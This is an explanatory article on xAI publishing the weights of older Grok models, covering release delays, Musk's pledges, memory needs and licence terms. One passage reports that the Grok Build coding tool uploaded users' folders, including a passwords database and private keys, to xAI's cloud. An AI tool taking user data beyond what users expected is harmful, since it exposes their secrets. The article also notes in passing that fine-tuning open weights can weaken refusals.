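# Publishing the weights of superseded flagship AI models, as xAI did with Grok

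## Closed models, open weights and the practice of releasing the older model

A company that builds a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can run the model on its own computers and answer requests that users send over the internet, or it can publish the model as a set of files for anyone to download. Some companies keep their newest model on their own computers and later publish an older one. xAI, the company Elon Musk set up to build the chatbot Grok, has published Grok-1 and Grok 2.5. It was later renamed SpaceXAI and is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence. Musk has also promised to publish Grok 3, and in February 2026 TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) reported that he had renewed the promise with a one-word "Yes" on X.

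When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he described a "general approach" of opening up the last version of Grok "when the next version is fully out", The Independent reported. Companies that publish models commonly hold back their best ones. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that studied downloadable models in 2024, observed that Meta, Google, Microsoft and others had released models, "though not always their most advanced models". xAI's approach is distinctive because the model it publishes used to be its best.

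### Weights, and what a download gives its owner

A language model is a very long calculation, f(x; θ), where x is the text so far, cut into fragments called tokens, and the result is a probability for every token that could come next. The symbol θ stands for the weights, a list of numbers that runs to hundreds of billions in Grok's case. During training, a program runs the model over an enormous body of text, compares its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of open source software, describes weights as learned parameters that "overlay the model architecture", the architecture being the fixed plan of the calculation. The architecture takes relatively little code, and most of the computing bill goes on finding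 the weights.

Most people use a model through its developer's website or through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. The user sends x, and the developer's servers compute f(x; θ) and return text, while θ stays on those servers. Someone who has downloaded θ can run the calculation on their own hardware, though a model of Grok's size needs a server with several specialised chips.

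Privacy is the most obvious gain. No outsider sees the requests, which benefits both a hospital working with patient records and a person writing malware. The owner of a copy can also change θ. Fine-tuning, which is brief further training on a small set of examples, can make a general model good at working with one firm's contracts, or weaken its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Some developers also sell fine-tuning through an API, but they run it on their own servers and decide which examples to accept. NTIA (2024) listed the freedom to modify models first among the benefits in the fact sheet accompanying its report, stating that published weights let other developers "build upon and adapt previous work", including small companies and researchers who could never pay for the original training.

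xAI no longer offers Grok 2 on its own service, but anyone who downloaded the weights can run the same model now and in ten years. This matters a good deal to scientists who want to repeat an experiment, because a hosted model can change or disappear between one paper and the next.

### What the developer gives up

Each of those freedoms removes a control that the developer used to have. While the model runs only on its own servers, a developer can log requests, notice that one account is assembling a phishing campaign piece by piece, and close the account. It can also run filters, which are separate programs that inspect each request and answer and block some of them. These filters are not part of θ, so a download does not include them.

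Hosting also lets a developer limit some models to approved users, which is impossible once anyone can copy the weights. In November 2026 Anthropic, a rival of xAI, released two models together. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, Fable 5.2 went to general users, while Mythos 5.2 was only for people who had passed a verification check for specialised cybersecurity or biomedical work.

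A company that keeps its model closed can also correct mistakes after launch. In August 2024 Grok was giving American voters false information about ballot deadlines. After several states' Secretaries of State complained, xAI changed the service to point users who asked about the election to an official voting site. This one change reached every user. If people had been running thousands of private copies, the officials would have had no single operator to ask for a correction.

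The last control is withdrawal, which can give a developer leverage even if it never follows through. In August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX, by then the owner of xAI, that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor, a coding tool SpaceX was buying, and proposed 12 November as the end date. According to Business Today's *OpenAI reverses course, keeps GPT 6 models on SpaceX owned Grok Build*, OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. After the deadline passed, OpenAI extended access for a while, and the two companies then reached an agreement with added protections on how customers may use the models and their outputs. OpenAI could get those terms because it could still cut off access. A developer that has published its weights can delete the download page but cannot withdraw copies people have already downloaded.

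After releasing a model's weights, the developer still has the licence, the legal terms attached to the files. These terms can forbid a great deal, as xAI's do for Grok 2.5, but the developer can enforce them only through the courts, after a breach, and against people it can find. They therefore do little to stop an anonymous user with a private server.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the controls it has over a hosted service, but it loses less if it monitors that service loosely. xAI launched its image and video tool, Grok Imagine, with safeguards against fake nude pictures of real people, and users got around them immediately.

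### Open weights and open source

Musk announced the Grok 2.5 release by saying that the model "is now open source", and most of the press repeated the phrase. He was wrong by the standard of the Open Source Initiative, whose 2024 Open Source AI Definition requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the developer must release the parameters, including the weights; the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data; and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system". Developers may withhold data they cannot lawfully share, but they must still describe it in full. This compromise was the most disputed part of the definition.

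The Initiative applies the same test to a model's parts, so weights count as "open source weights" only if they come with the code and data information used to produce them. When the definition appeared, The Decoder pointed out that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, two of the most widely used downloadable model families, do not meet it. Grok 2.5 does not meet it either. Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* notes that xAI released only the weights, under a restrictive licence.

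Such models are accurately called "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the weights, whatever the licence allows. Users can run and alter the model, but without the training data they cannot rebuild it from scratch or look up what went into it. They have to test it to find out whether it has an odd political slant or can recite somebody's private letters. The missing data hardly matters for misuse, which requires only running and altering the model. It matters much more to researchers and to anyone who defends publication on grounds of transparency.

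### Base models and post-training

Open-weight models can differ greatly depending on the stage of training at which the developer saved the weights. In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model learns to predict text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "What is the capital of Peru?", it may follow it with "What is the capital of Chile?", because quiz sheets list one question after another.

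Post-training turns a pretrained model into one that answers requests. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, which teaches the model to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, a program or a person scores the model's attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also use post-training to teach the model to reason at length before it answers and to refuse some requests.

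In November 2026, while xAI was preparing Grok 4.8, Musk gave an unusually plain account of the training sequence. The News International's *Elon Musk announces Grok 4.8 featuring a full C++ stack rewrite* reproduces the post, in which he wrote that pre-training was done, that the fine-tuning data had needed a lot of cleaning, and that the model was now in reinforcement learning, where "the evals" (test scores) "are starting to climb". He published no scores, so the size of the climb is unknown, but the order of the stages is useful to know because a good share of what users recognise as a model's ability arrives after the base model is complete.

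xAI's first release, in March 2024, was the base model behind the Grok chatbot, "not fine-tuned for any particular task", according to The Verge Today's *Grok goes open source*. Subscribers to X, Musk's social network, had been using a version with further training. Anyone who wanted a chatbot from the download had to do the post-training themselves, but because refusals come from post-training, there were few or none to remove. A post-trained release is usable at once, with refusals built into its weights, though further training can weaken them.

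### Flagships and generations

A developer's flagship is its best model at a given time, and a successor is the model that takes over that place. Musk called Grok 2.5 "our best model last year", in the post that Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5* quotes, which is as good a description of a superseded flagship as any. (The name is his. The download page calls the model Grok 2, as BetaNews' *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* shows.)

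A generation is the span from one flagship to the next, and its length varies, although people in the industry use the word as if it were a unit of time. Going by whole version numbers, Grok-2 followed Grok-1 after about nine months, Grok 3 came six months after that, and Grok 4 not quite five months later. In November 2026, sixteen months after Grok 4, Musk was still talking about Grok 5 as a future model.

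It is also not obvious that only whole-number versions should count as generations. xAI released Grok 4.5 in July 2026 and Grok 4.6 five weeks later, and SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) called the newer one the flagship in its headline. "One generation behind" could mean five weeks if every point release starts a generation, or a year and a half if only whole-number versions do.

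The gap in capability between one version and the next also varies. Axios' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 3 chatbot* (2025) reported that Musk called Grok 3 "an order of magnitude more capable than Grok 2", but capability has no agreed unit for checking a tenfold gain. He also gave a tenfold figure for training compute, which can be measured, though users don't experience it directly. Some point releases, by contrast, are modest adjustments. New versions also come out quickly enough to confuse reporters. When xAI published Grok 2.5, Grok 4 had been out for six weeks, yet *Grok 3 will be out in six months, says Elon Musk* (Alomar, 2025) described Grok 2.5 as the company's current chatbot and Grok 3 as its newest.

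### Whether the wait restricts anything

Until the weights are released, anyone who accepts the terms and pays any charge can still use the closed model through the website or the API. Without the weights, though, they can't run it privately, alter it freely or be sure of keeping it. So if the delay restricts anyone, it restricts people who need one of those things, such as researchers and small firms, and also anyone who wants to work unobserved or remove the model's refusals.

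Whether it restricts even them depends on other developers. The release delay is the time from a model's first public availability to the publication of its weights. The open-model lag is the time from the same starting point to the first open-weight model, from any developer, that matches the closed one on some stated measure. Suppose a company publishes its model's weights after twelve months. If a competitor's open-weight model caught up in month five, downloaders went without the capability for five months, and for the other seven the company withheld only its own version of it. If no open-weight model had caught up by month twelve, downloaders went without the capability for the full twelve months, until the company's release. In general, the capability becomes downloadable after the shorter of the two times. NTIA advised the government to track the open-model lag. Benton Institute's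 *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* summarizes that advice and lists "assessing the lag time" between leading closed models and open ones first under evaluating evidence.

Much hangs on "some stated measure", because a model can match another on a mathematics test and trail it badly at writing software.

People who argue about the practice tend to take one of three positions on the one-generation delay. Some think it is too short, because the old model can still be misused and its weights can't be recalled. Critics in Alomar's report on Grok 2.5 were worried about misuse. Others think the delay is too long, because weights released after the field has moved on do little for transparency or competition. A third group thinks the delay is irrelevant, because other open-weight models set the pace. When the Grok 2.5 weights came out, Beebom already listed four Chinese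 model families, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, as the leaders among downloadable models.

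## xAI's releases and pledges from Grok-1 to Grok 3

In February 2025, Musk said xAI would publish the weights of each version of Grok once the next one was fully out. The company has published two sets of weights since it launched Grok in November 2023. It released Grok-1 while that was still its newest model, and Grok-2 when Grok 4 was already on the market. Musk promised the Grok 3 weights for about February 2026, but xAI had still not published them at the end of November 2026.

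Each release delay in the table runs from the day people outside the company could first use the model. For models that remain closed, the count stops at 29 November 2026.

| Model | First available | Successor | Weights published | Release delay | What Musk had promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 3 November 2023, as a preview | Grok-1.5, announced 29 March 2024 | 17 March 2024 | 135 days | On 11 March 2024: within a week |
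| Grok-1.5 | 15 May 2024, to all X Premium subscribers | Grok-2, 20 August 2024 | No | 928 days so far | Nothing specific |
| Grok-2 | 20 August 2024 | Grok 3, 17 February 2025 | 23 August 2025 | 368 days | In February 2025: once Grok 3 was fully out |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | No | 650 days so far | In August 2025: in about six months |

### Grok-1, published ahead of its successor

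On 3 November 2023 xAI began letting selected paying X subscribers try Grok, which it described as a very early beta built on two months of training. On 11 March 2024 Musk posted that the company would open the model within a week, and it did so six days later. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's xAI releases Grok-1* (2024) noted that the release had been announced.

xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) is a notice of a few short paragraphs. In it the company identified the files as the raw result of a pre-training run that ended in October 2023. It gave no reason for the release and made no commitment about later models. Musk supplied the reasons himself. According to TechRadar's *Elon Musk's Grok AI has now been open sourced*, he said developers and researchers would be able to look into the model, build on it and possibly influence its later versions. He was also suing OpenAI at the time. He had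 co-founded that company and was accusing it of abandoning its original altruistic purpose, so an open Grok made a useful contrast.

xAI published the Grok-1 weights before it had announced a successor. It announced Grok-1.5 twelve days later, and all X Premium subscribers got the new model only on 15 May, 59 days after the release of the weights. On 26 March, Musk extended the Grok chatbot from the most expensive X subscription to a cheaper one, so xAI was still finding new customers for Grok while anyone could download the model underneath it. People now tend to cite Grok-1 as the start of xAI's habit of opening older models, and TechBriefly wrongly presented it as a previous-generation model that xAI opened after newer versions had stabilised.

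xAI published Grok-1's weights sooner after launch than it did for later models, but it has never published the further-trained version that subscribers were using. The public therefore waited 135 days for only the base model. That figure is an upper bound because it counts from a preview for selected subscribers, which a stricter reader might not accept as public availability.

Grok-1.5 rarely comes up in accounts of xAI's openness. It brought better reasoning and a 128,000-token context window, and it was the company's best model until Grok-2 replaced it in the summer of 2024. xAI has never published its weights. Musk had not yet announced a general approach to releasing weights when Grok-2 came out, so xAI broke no promise by withholding them. But between August 2024 and July 2025, xAI replaced three flagships whose weights it had not yet published (Grok-1.5, Grok-2 and Grok 3), and it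 has since published the weights of only one.

### Grok-2 and the meaning of "fully out"

xAI announced Grok-2 on 14 August 2024, put a smaller version called Grok-2 mini into service the same day, and released the full model on 20 August. It replaced Grok-2 with Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and at that launch Musk described the general approach. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok 2 is going open source* expected the weights "shortly". The same report presented the plan as a deliberate contrast with OpenAI, whose most powerful models were all closed, and warned that nobody yet knew how open the open version would be.

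Musk did not define "fully out", and Grok 3 came out in steps. Subscribers to the top X tier had it on the first day and free users three days later. xAI opened an API for it in April, and Microsoft announced it for its Azure cloud service in May. On the reading most generous to xAI, the condition for publishing Grok-2 was met by the end of May 2025. xAI published the Grok-2 weights in late August, 187 days after it launched Grok 3 and 45 days after it launched Grok 4. Musk's condition set an earliest date for a release but no latest one, so xAI could wait as long as it liked without strictly contradicting him.

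In early August 2025 Musk said again that xAI would open Grok 2, Deccan Chronicle reported, and this time xAI released the files within the month. OpenAI had just released two open-weight reasoning models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Jiang, in *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, attributed both companies' releases to an effort by American firms to challenge Chinese developers, who led in downloadable models. He quoted Zhou Hongyi, chief executive of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, who argued that free Chinese models were winning over American businesses and universities and forcing American laboratories to rethink.

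The timing fits that explanation, but Zhou's company builds AI products, and Jiang's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, one of the Chinese developers in question (the article discloses this). Musk did not give competition as his reason. He came closest in a separate post that Alomar quoted, where he predicted that xAI would soon overtake every company except Google, and then Google too, and that "companies in China will be the toughest" competitors. He was writing about the race in general and did not mention open weights.

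The 368-day figure may be too high, because Musk called the published model Grok 2.5, and xAI never launched a model under that name. xAI's *Grok 2*, the description that accompanies the files, calls it "a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". If Musk's label refers to a later update of Grok-2, the delay should be counted from a date after August 2024. xAI was using the model by 31 December 2024 at the latest, so the delay was at least 235 days. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* treats the two names as one model, and 368 days is the natural figure when counting from Grok-2's release.

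### "In about 6 months"

When Musk announced the release of the Grok 2.5 weights on the weekend of 23 August 2025, he wrote that "Grok 3 will be made open source in about 6 months." This is the only dated commitment he has made about a Grok model more than a few weeks ahead.

Musk's promise to publish Grok 3 in about half a year already departed from the February formula. Grok 4 had been available to subscribers and through the API since 9 July, so under that formula Grok 3 was due almost immediately. Had xAI published it on the promised date, 23 February 2026, the release delay would have been 371 days, almost the same as for Grok-2. In the autumn of 2025, an observer could reasonably have concluded that xAI published each main model about a year after launch, regardless of when its successor came out. That was a guess based on one completed case and one promise, and xAI then missed the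 promised date.

Musk confirmed the plan to open Grok 3 with a one-word "Yes" on Sunday 8 February 2026, fifteen days before the six months were up. TechBriefly wrote that the confirmation "fulfills a pledge Musk made in August 2025", but only releasing the weights could fulfill it. LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026) said xAI would "soon" open the model, though Musk had not said when. A company about to meet its deadline would ordinarily have named the day by then.

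Both sites linked the answer to xAI's publication in late January of the code that chooses which posts X users see, and treated both as a sign of openness. Less than a week before the "Yes", Musk had announced that SpaceX was buying xAI, in a deal that TechBriefly said valued xAI at $250 billion. A larger company, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, was now responsible for the promise. There is no evidence that this changed the plan for Grok 3.

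### The answer in court

The date passed without a release. As far as the record shows, Musk next spoke about it under oath, when his lawsuit against OpenAI came to trial in Oakland, California, in the last week of April 2026. Musk, the first witness, presented himself as a guardian of AI safety and reminded the court that he had thought up OpenAI's name, "which means open source".

On Thursday 30 April, the second day of cross-examination, OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, challenged Musk on openness, in an exchange recorded in The Verge's live coverage of the trial (Lopatto and Robertson, 2026, *Law*). Savitt produced old emails in which Musk had seemed comfortable with OpenAI keeping some of its work closed. In one, Musk had answered "yup" to a suggestion that it would make sense to be less open as AI advanced. Savitt then asked whether Musk had made xAI's own advanced versions of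 Grok open source. Musk replied, "No, but it will."

Musk's "No" confirms that the weights were still not out 66 days after the promised date. "It will" is harder to interpret. Robertson wrote that entry as a summary while the lawyers talked, so "advanced versions" may be her shorthand for a longer question, and "it" could mean Grok or the company. Musk named no model and no month, which makes this his vaguest promise. Read broadly, it covers Grok 4 and everything after it, which would also make it his widest.

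Savitt apparently did not press him on when, and Musk said only four words about Grok's openness on the one occasion when a hostile lawyer could question him about it. Pressing him might not have achieved much. Musk said in court that he could not answer questions about SpaceX because it was about to offer shares to the public, and American securities rules limit what a company can publicly say during this "quiet period". Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* reported that this also let him avoid elaborating on xAI after he acknowledged that it, too, was a for-profit company. The judge had also kept the safety details of particular products out of the trial.

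The jury later rejected the case because Musk had sued too late, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The verdict did not depend on which of the two companies had been more open.

### Where Grok 3 stands

xAI has used two places for its weights. Grok-1 is listed on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and Grok-2 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. On 23 September 2026 the GitHub account, which now carries the name SpaceXAI, had nine public repositories, or project folders. Grok-1 was the only model among them, and xAI had last touched it in August 2024. That alone would not settle the matter, since Grok-2 never appeared there either. But at the end of November the public record of xAI's model releases still consisted of Grok-1 and Grok-2, with no Grok 3 on either site and nothing from the Grok 4 family.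 The promised date was by then 279 days in the past.

The rest of the GitHub account helps explain why this is easy to miss. It holds the X feed code, the standing instructions xAI gives its chatbot, and tools for programmers who build on the API. In July 2026 xAI added the code of Grok Build, a tool that lets a model write and edit software on the user's computer, after users discovered that it could upload a whole folder of their files to xAI's cloud storage. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) describes a user who watched it take his passwords database, photos and private keys. Musk promised to delete the data, and within about a day of the outcry xAI had switched off the uploads and published the tool's code.

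The Grok Build release can accurately be called open source. It lets programmers check what the tool does with files, which was the complaint, but Grok Build contains no weights and needs a model from somewhere else to do anything. The same is true of the feed code. Counting xAI's open-source announcements through 2026 would suggest that the company was steadily becoming more open, but the number of models it had opened stayed at two.

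Musk's other announcements that July followed the same pattern. NDTV Profit's *Open-Source Tesla, Starship Flight And More* (2026) lists those he made on one Saturday. He promised to open all code connected with X the following month and have outside auditors examine it, and he said Tesla would open the design and software of its Model S and Model X cars. He also gave a schedule for new Grok models. The article does not mention Grok 3's weights, which were five months late.

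The schedule in that round-up gives a rough idea of how far to trust Musk's dates. He said Grok 4.6 would arrive in two weeks and Grok 4.7 in four. Grok 4.6 came out on 12 August, after eighteen days, and Grok 4.7 on 21 September, after eight weeks, though the company badly wanted to ship both. His record on releasing weights looks similar over short periods. He kept his March 2024 pledge in six days and his early August 2025 pledge in a few weeks at most, and has missed only the one he made months ahead. There are too few cases to be sure, but Musk's pledges to open a model seem most reliable when the files are nearly ready.

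### What xAI has said about the delay

Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have explained why the release of Grok 3's weights is late. The company's pages contain no notice postponing it. Musk has not withdrawn the promise, and in his two public remarks since making it, the "Yes" and the courtroom answer, he spoke as though the plan still stood.

The quiet period might explain some of the silence in the spring, but it is a poor explanation for the silence in the autumn. SpaceX had completed its share offering by late July, when NDTV Profit described a Starship launch as the first since the company went public. Musk had also said "it will" in federal court despite the share offering.

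xAI may have had a commercial reason to hold back Grok 3. TechBriefly reported in February 2026 that the model was still running features on X, so releasing its weights would have meant publishing a model the company was still using. xAI had done that once before, with Grok-1, but it published only the base model and held back the version trained as a chatbot. It is unknown whether xAI considered the same compromise for Grok 3. Musk promised "Grok 3", so a base model alone would arguably fulfill his promise but disappoint most of the people waiting for the release.

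There is no timetable for releasing the later models' weights. Musk's general approach may already apply to Grok 4, depending on whether he counts Grok 4.5 or the unreleased Grok 5 as its successor.

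## What the Grok downloads contain and what their licences allow

xAI published its two models in quite different states. Grok-1 is a base model under a standard licence that lets people do almost anything with it. Grok 2, Musk's Grok 2.5, is a post-trained chatbot under a licence that xAI wrote itself and can revoke. xAI disclosed very little about how it made either one.

### Mixture-of-experts models

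Both are mixture-of-experts models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and in an ordinary model every weight takes part in the calculation for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many of the weights sit in parallel blocks called experts, and in each layer a small component called a router picks a few of those blocks for each token. (The name is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry. Training settles what each block does.)

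Grok-1 has 64 layers, and its router picks two of eight experts for each token, according to a guide to running the model by the chip maker AMD. xAI's release notice gives the total as 314 billion parameters, or weights, with 25% of them active on any one token, which is about 79 billion. The design saves computation but not memory, because the router may pick any of the eight experts for the next token, so the server has to keep all of them in memory.

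Grok 2 has fewer parameters than Grok-1 but uses more of them for each token, so it needs a lot of computation for its size. Dell's catalogue of models for its servers lists it at 269.5 billion parameters, and the technical blog post *LLM Architecture Evolution* (2025) puts the number active for each token at 115 billion, nearly 50% more than in Grok-1. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who compares model designs in his online magazine, found a likely reason in the published architecture. Besides its eight experts, Grok 2 has an extra block, twice the usual width, that runs for every token. He also noted that using a few large experts was by then an older design. Newer models use many small ones, and DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters, activates only 37 billion at a time.

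### How much memory they need

A model's weights take up memory equal to the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes used to store each one. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. Rounding them to 8 bits, or one byte, is a form of quantization that halves the memory but loses some accuracy.

The Grok 2 download almost certainly stores each weight in two bytes. xAI tells downloaders to expect 42 files totalling about 500 GB, and warns that the download may fail and need several attempts. At two bytes each, the model's 269.5 billion weights take up 539 billion bytes, which is 502 GB if a gigabyte means 2³⁰ bytes, as it often does in computing.

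For running the model, xAI specifies eight GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing) with more than 40 GB of memory each, and a setting that reduces each weight to 8 bits, or one byte. Each GPU then holds 269.5 GB ÷ 8 = 33.7 GB of weights, leaving at least 6 GB for the model's working memory, which grows with the length of the conversation. At two bytes per weight, each GPU would need 67.4 GB for the weights, far more than a 40 GB GPU has.

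Grok-1 has more parameters than Grok-2 but a smaller download, because xAI had already rounded its weights to 8 bits. The files listed in xAI's *grok-1* total 318 GB. Split across eight GPUs, the weights take up 39.3 GB on each, which just fits in 40 GB of memory. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, estimated that the model would need 320 GB of GPU memory. AMD gave a figure of about 640 GB for running it at 16 bits, of which the weights alone take up 628 GB. Anyone who adapts Grok-1 has to start from the rounded weights, and storing them at 16 bits does not restore the lost detail.

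| | Grok-1 | Grok 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 314 billion | 269.5 billion |
| Active on each token | About 79 billion | About 115 billion |
| Stage of training | Base model | Post-trained |
| Download | 318 GB | About 500 GB in 42 files |
| Weights at two bytes, total and per GPU | 628 GB, 78.5 GB | 539 GB, 67.4 GB |
| Weights at one byte, total and per GPU | 314 GB, 39.3 GB | 269.5 GB, 33.7 GB |
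| Licence | Apache 2.0 | xAI Community License |

The buyers of such hardware are mostly cloud companies, large firms, government laboratories and well-funded universities. Dell matched Grok 2 to its XE9680, a server that holds eight Nvidia H100 chips with 80 GB each, enough to run the model at two bytes per parameter. At the same precision, Grok-1's weights alone would almost fill that server's 640 GB of memory. AMD said that few single machines could run Grok-1 at that precision, and that those with its MI300X chip were among them. This was advertising, but the chip's 192 GB of memory supports the claim.

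Even with the chips, Grok-1 can be hard to run, because xAI used JAX, a programming framework in which new hardware is hard to support. Dell's *Running Grok-1 on JAX with Multiple GPUs* (2024), published five months after the weights, explains this difficulty and describes how engineers got the model working on an XE9680 with AMD chips.

The largest gaming cards of 2025 had 32 GB of memory, so even eight of them could not hold Grok 2 at one byte per parameter. A hobbyist could instead rent a server by the hour or round the weights much further. *Grok-1-GGUF*, by a volunteer called Arki05, provides unofficial versions of Grok-1 for llama.cpp, a program that can run models on ordinary computers. One version uses roughly three bits per weight and comes in nine pieces. At three bits, 314 billion parameters take up about 118 GB, which fits in the main memory of a well-equipped workstation, though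 the model will produce text slowly and the rounding reduces its accuracy.

### Grok-1's Apache licence

Apache 2.0 is one of the most common open source software licences. It lets anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the work, provided they pass on the licence and its notices and mark the files they changed. The licensor cannot revoke it, but anyone who sues claiming that the work infringes a patent loses the patent rights the licence gave them. A company may build a product on Grok-1, charge for it, and use the model's outputs to train a competitor to Grok.

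The notes that accompany the code, xAI's *Grok-1*, limit the licence to the Grok-1 weights and the source files in the project folder, which contain the code for running the model. xAI did not publish the software it used to train Grok-1, which it wrote with JAX and the programming language Rust.

### The xAI Community License

xAI wrote its own licence for Grok 2 and changed it after the release. ZDNET's *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* quoted the wording that came with the files in August, which made an exception for fine-tuning "Grok 2". In the version last updated on 4 November (xAI, 2025), the same sentence refers to "xAI Materials". xAI would have needed that edit if it meant to use the licence for later models too, though it has not said that this was the reason.

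Under the Grok 2.5 licence, research and non-commercial use are free, and commercial use is allowed "solely if you and your affiliates abide by" the guardrails in xAI's Acceptable Use Policy. In summary, these are to obey the law, to do no harm to people or property, and to respect guardrails and not mislead. The Decoder correctly reported that businesses could use the model if they followed xAI's guidelines. Beebom called the licence non-commercial, and Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* described the permitted uses as "primarily non‑commercial or tightly controlled commercial".

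That condition adds less than it appears to, because a later clause requires every licensee, including academics, to follow the same policy. The condition does make a business responsible for its affiliates, so the business could lose the right to use the model if a sister company breaches the policy. A larger concern for the business is that the policy is a separate web page, so what counts as a breach depends on a document outside the agreement.

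The strictest limit in the Grok 2 licence is that licensees may not use the weights, anything derived from them or their outputs "to train, create, or improve" any foundational, large language or general-purpose model, except by fine-tuning Grok 2 itself. This rules out distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, for universities as well as rival companies. Yet two clauses later, xAI states that the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations" on any use, modification or sharing of outputs. The two clauses conflict when someone trains a new model on text that Grok 2 generated. Courts often read a contradiction against the party that drafted it, which would favour the licensee, but they also often prefer a specific clause to a general one, which would favour xAI. Texas law governs the agreement, and any dispute has to go to the courts of Tarrant County,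 which includes Fort Worth.

The attribution terms require anyone who distributes the model, a derivative or a product that incorporates it to include the licence agreement and a copyright notice, and to prominently display the words "Powered by xAI".

The licence differs most from Apache 2.0 in its termination terms. xAI grants a "revocable" right without setting a notice period or listing grounds for revoking it. A breach ends the licence at once, and the licensee must then delete all copies of the model and its derivatives, so a firm could lose a year of fine-tuning. The licence also ends for anyone who files or voluntarily joins a lawsuit claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright, unless the other side sued first. For example, a novelist who sued xAI for training Grok 2 on her books would lose the right to run the model.

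Several smaller terms also favour xAI. Users who send xAI feedback grant it an irrevocable licence to use that feedback. xAI can transfer the agreement in a merger, but a licensee needs xAI's written consent to transfer it. xAI caps its liability at $100.

The Open Source Initiative's definition requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, so either the ban on training other models or the acceptable use policy is enough to keep Grok 2 from being open source. ScanCode, a database programmers use to identify software licences, lists the agreement as "Proprietary Free", meaning that the owner keeps control but charges nothing. Grok-1 meets the definition's licence requirements but not the others, because xAI withheld the training code and any useful description of the data.

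### What xAI left out

The European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Centre for Language Studies and the Dutch Research Council, assesses Grok 2 under twelve headings. In the version of 9 April 2026, xAI fully satisfies only one, by providing the weights of the finished model. The reviewers found no information about the data for either stage of training, no base-model weights, no training code or documentation for it, no hardware details, no preprint or peer-reviewed paper, and no datasheet (a standard description of a dataset). The Open Source Initiative does not recognise the licence. xAI did write a model card, which would normally describe a model's abilities, limits and testing, but the reviewers noted that it covers only how to run the model.

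The Grok-1 package on Hugging Face contains just as little besides the weights, with a README file of less than a kilobyte, a short release file and a small settings file. Willison remarked that xAI had revealed very little about the training data beyond "a large amount of text data".

Neither package includes a safety evaluation, though developers sometimes publish tests of how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how much it could help somebody carry out an attack. Anyone who downloads Grok 2 accepts under the licence that they are "responsible for implementing appropriate safety measures, including filters and human oversight". A hospital or school would have to do its own testing to learn which filters it needed.

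The two releases also provide different versions of their models, one base and one post-trained. A researcher would need both versions of the same model to measure how xAI's post-training changed that model's refusals or political opinions.

### Who has used the weights

By October 2025, Grok-1's code had 50,500 stars on GitHub, where a star works as a bookmark, and users had made 8,400 copies of the project, according to SpaceXAI's account page. The company's next most popular project, its chatbot instructions, had 3,600 stars. On Hugging Face, xAI's *grok-1* had about 2,290 likes. These numbers measure interest much better than use, because starring a project takes one click, while running the model takes eight expensive chips.

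The evidence for Grok 2 is firmer and suggests little use. Its Hugging Face page showed 9,066 downloads for the preceding month. That figure is an upper bound on the number of people who downloaded the model, because the site counts requests for certain small files, and one automated system can make many of them. Users had published seven fine-tuned versions, one merge with another model and ten quantized versions.

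No inference provider was hosting Grok 2. These companies run open-weight models on their own servers and sell access, and most people without a large server use such models through them. The page has a button for requesting a provider, and its counter stood at 92. xAI has also withdrawn Grok 2 from its own service, so anyone who wants to use it has to find the hardware. The cost of running so many active parameters would put a host off, as would a licence that xAI can revoke, but weak demand may be enough to explain why no provider hosted it. Dell has since marked the model as deprecated in its catalogue, which means it may remove the listing.

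Published research has mostly cited Grok-1 without running it. *MoRE* (2026), which proposes a more efficient router for mixture-of-experts models, lists xAI's release notice among its references. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) has a paragraph on Grok-1 that repeats the scores xAI announced in November 2023, which were 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 63.2% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. It lists the memory requirement as "unspecified" and wrongly credits the release to OpenAI. Neither paper is evidence that the weights were useful to anyone. The clearest cases of people running Grok-1 are demonstrations by AMD and Dell, which sell chips and servers.

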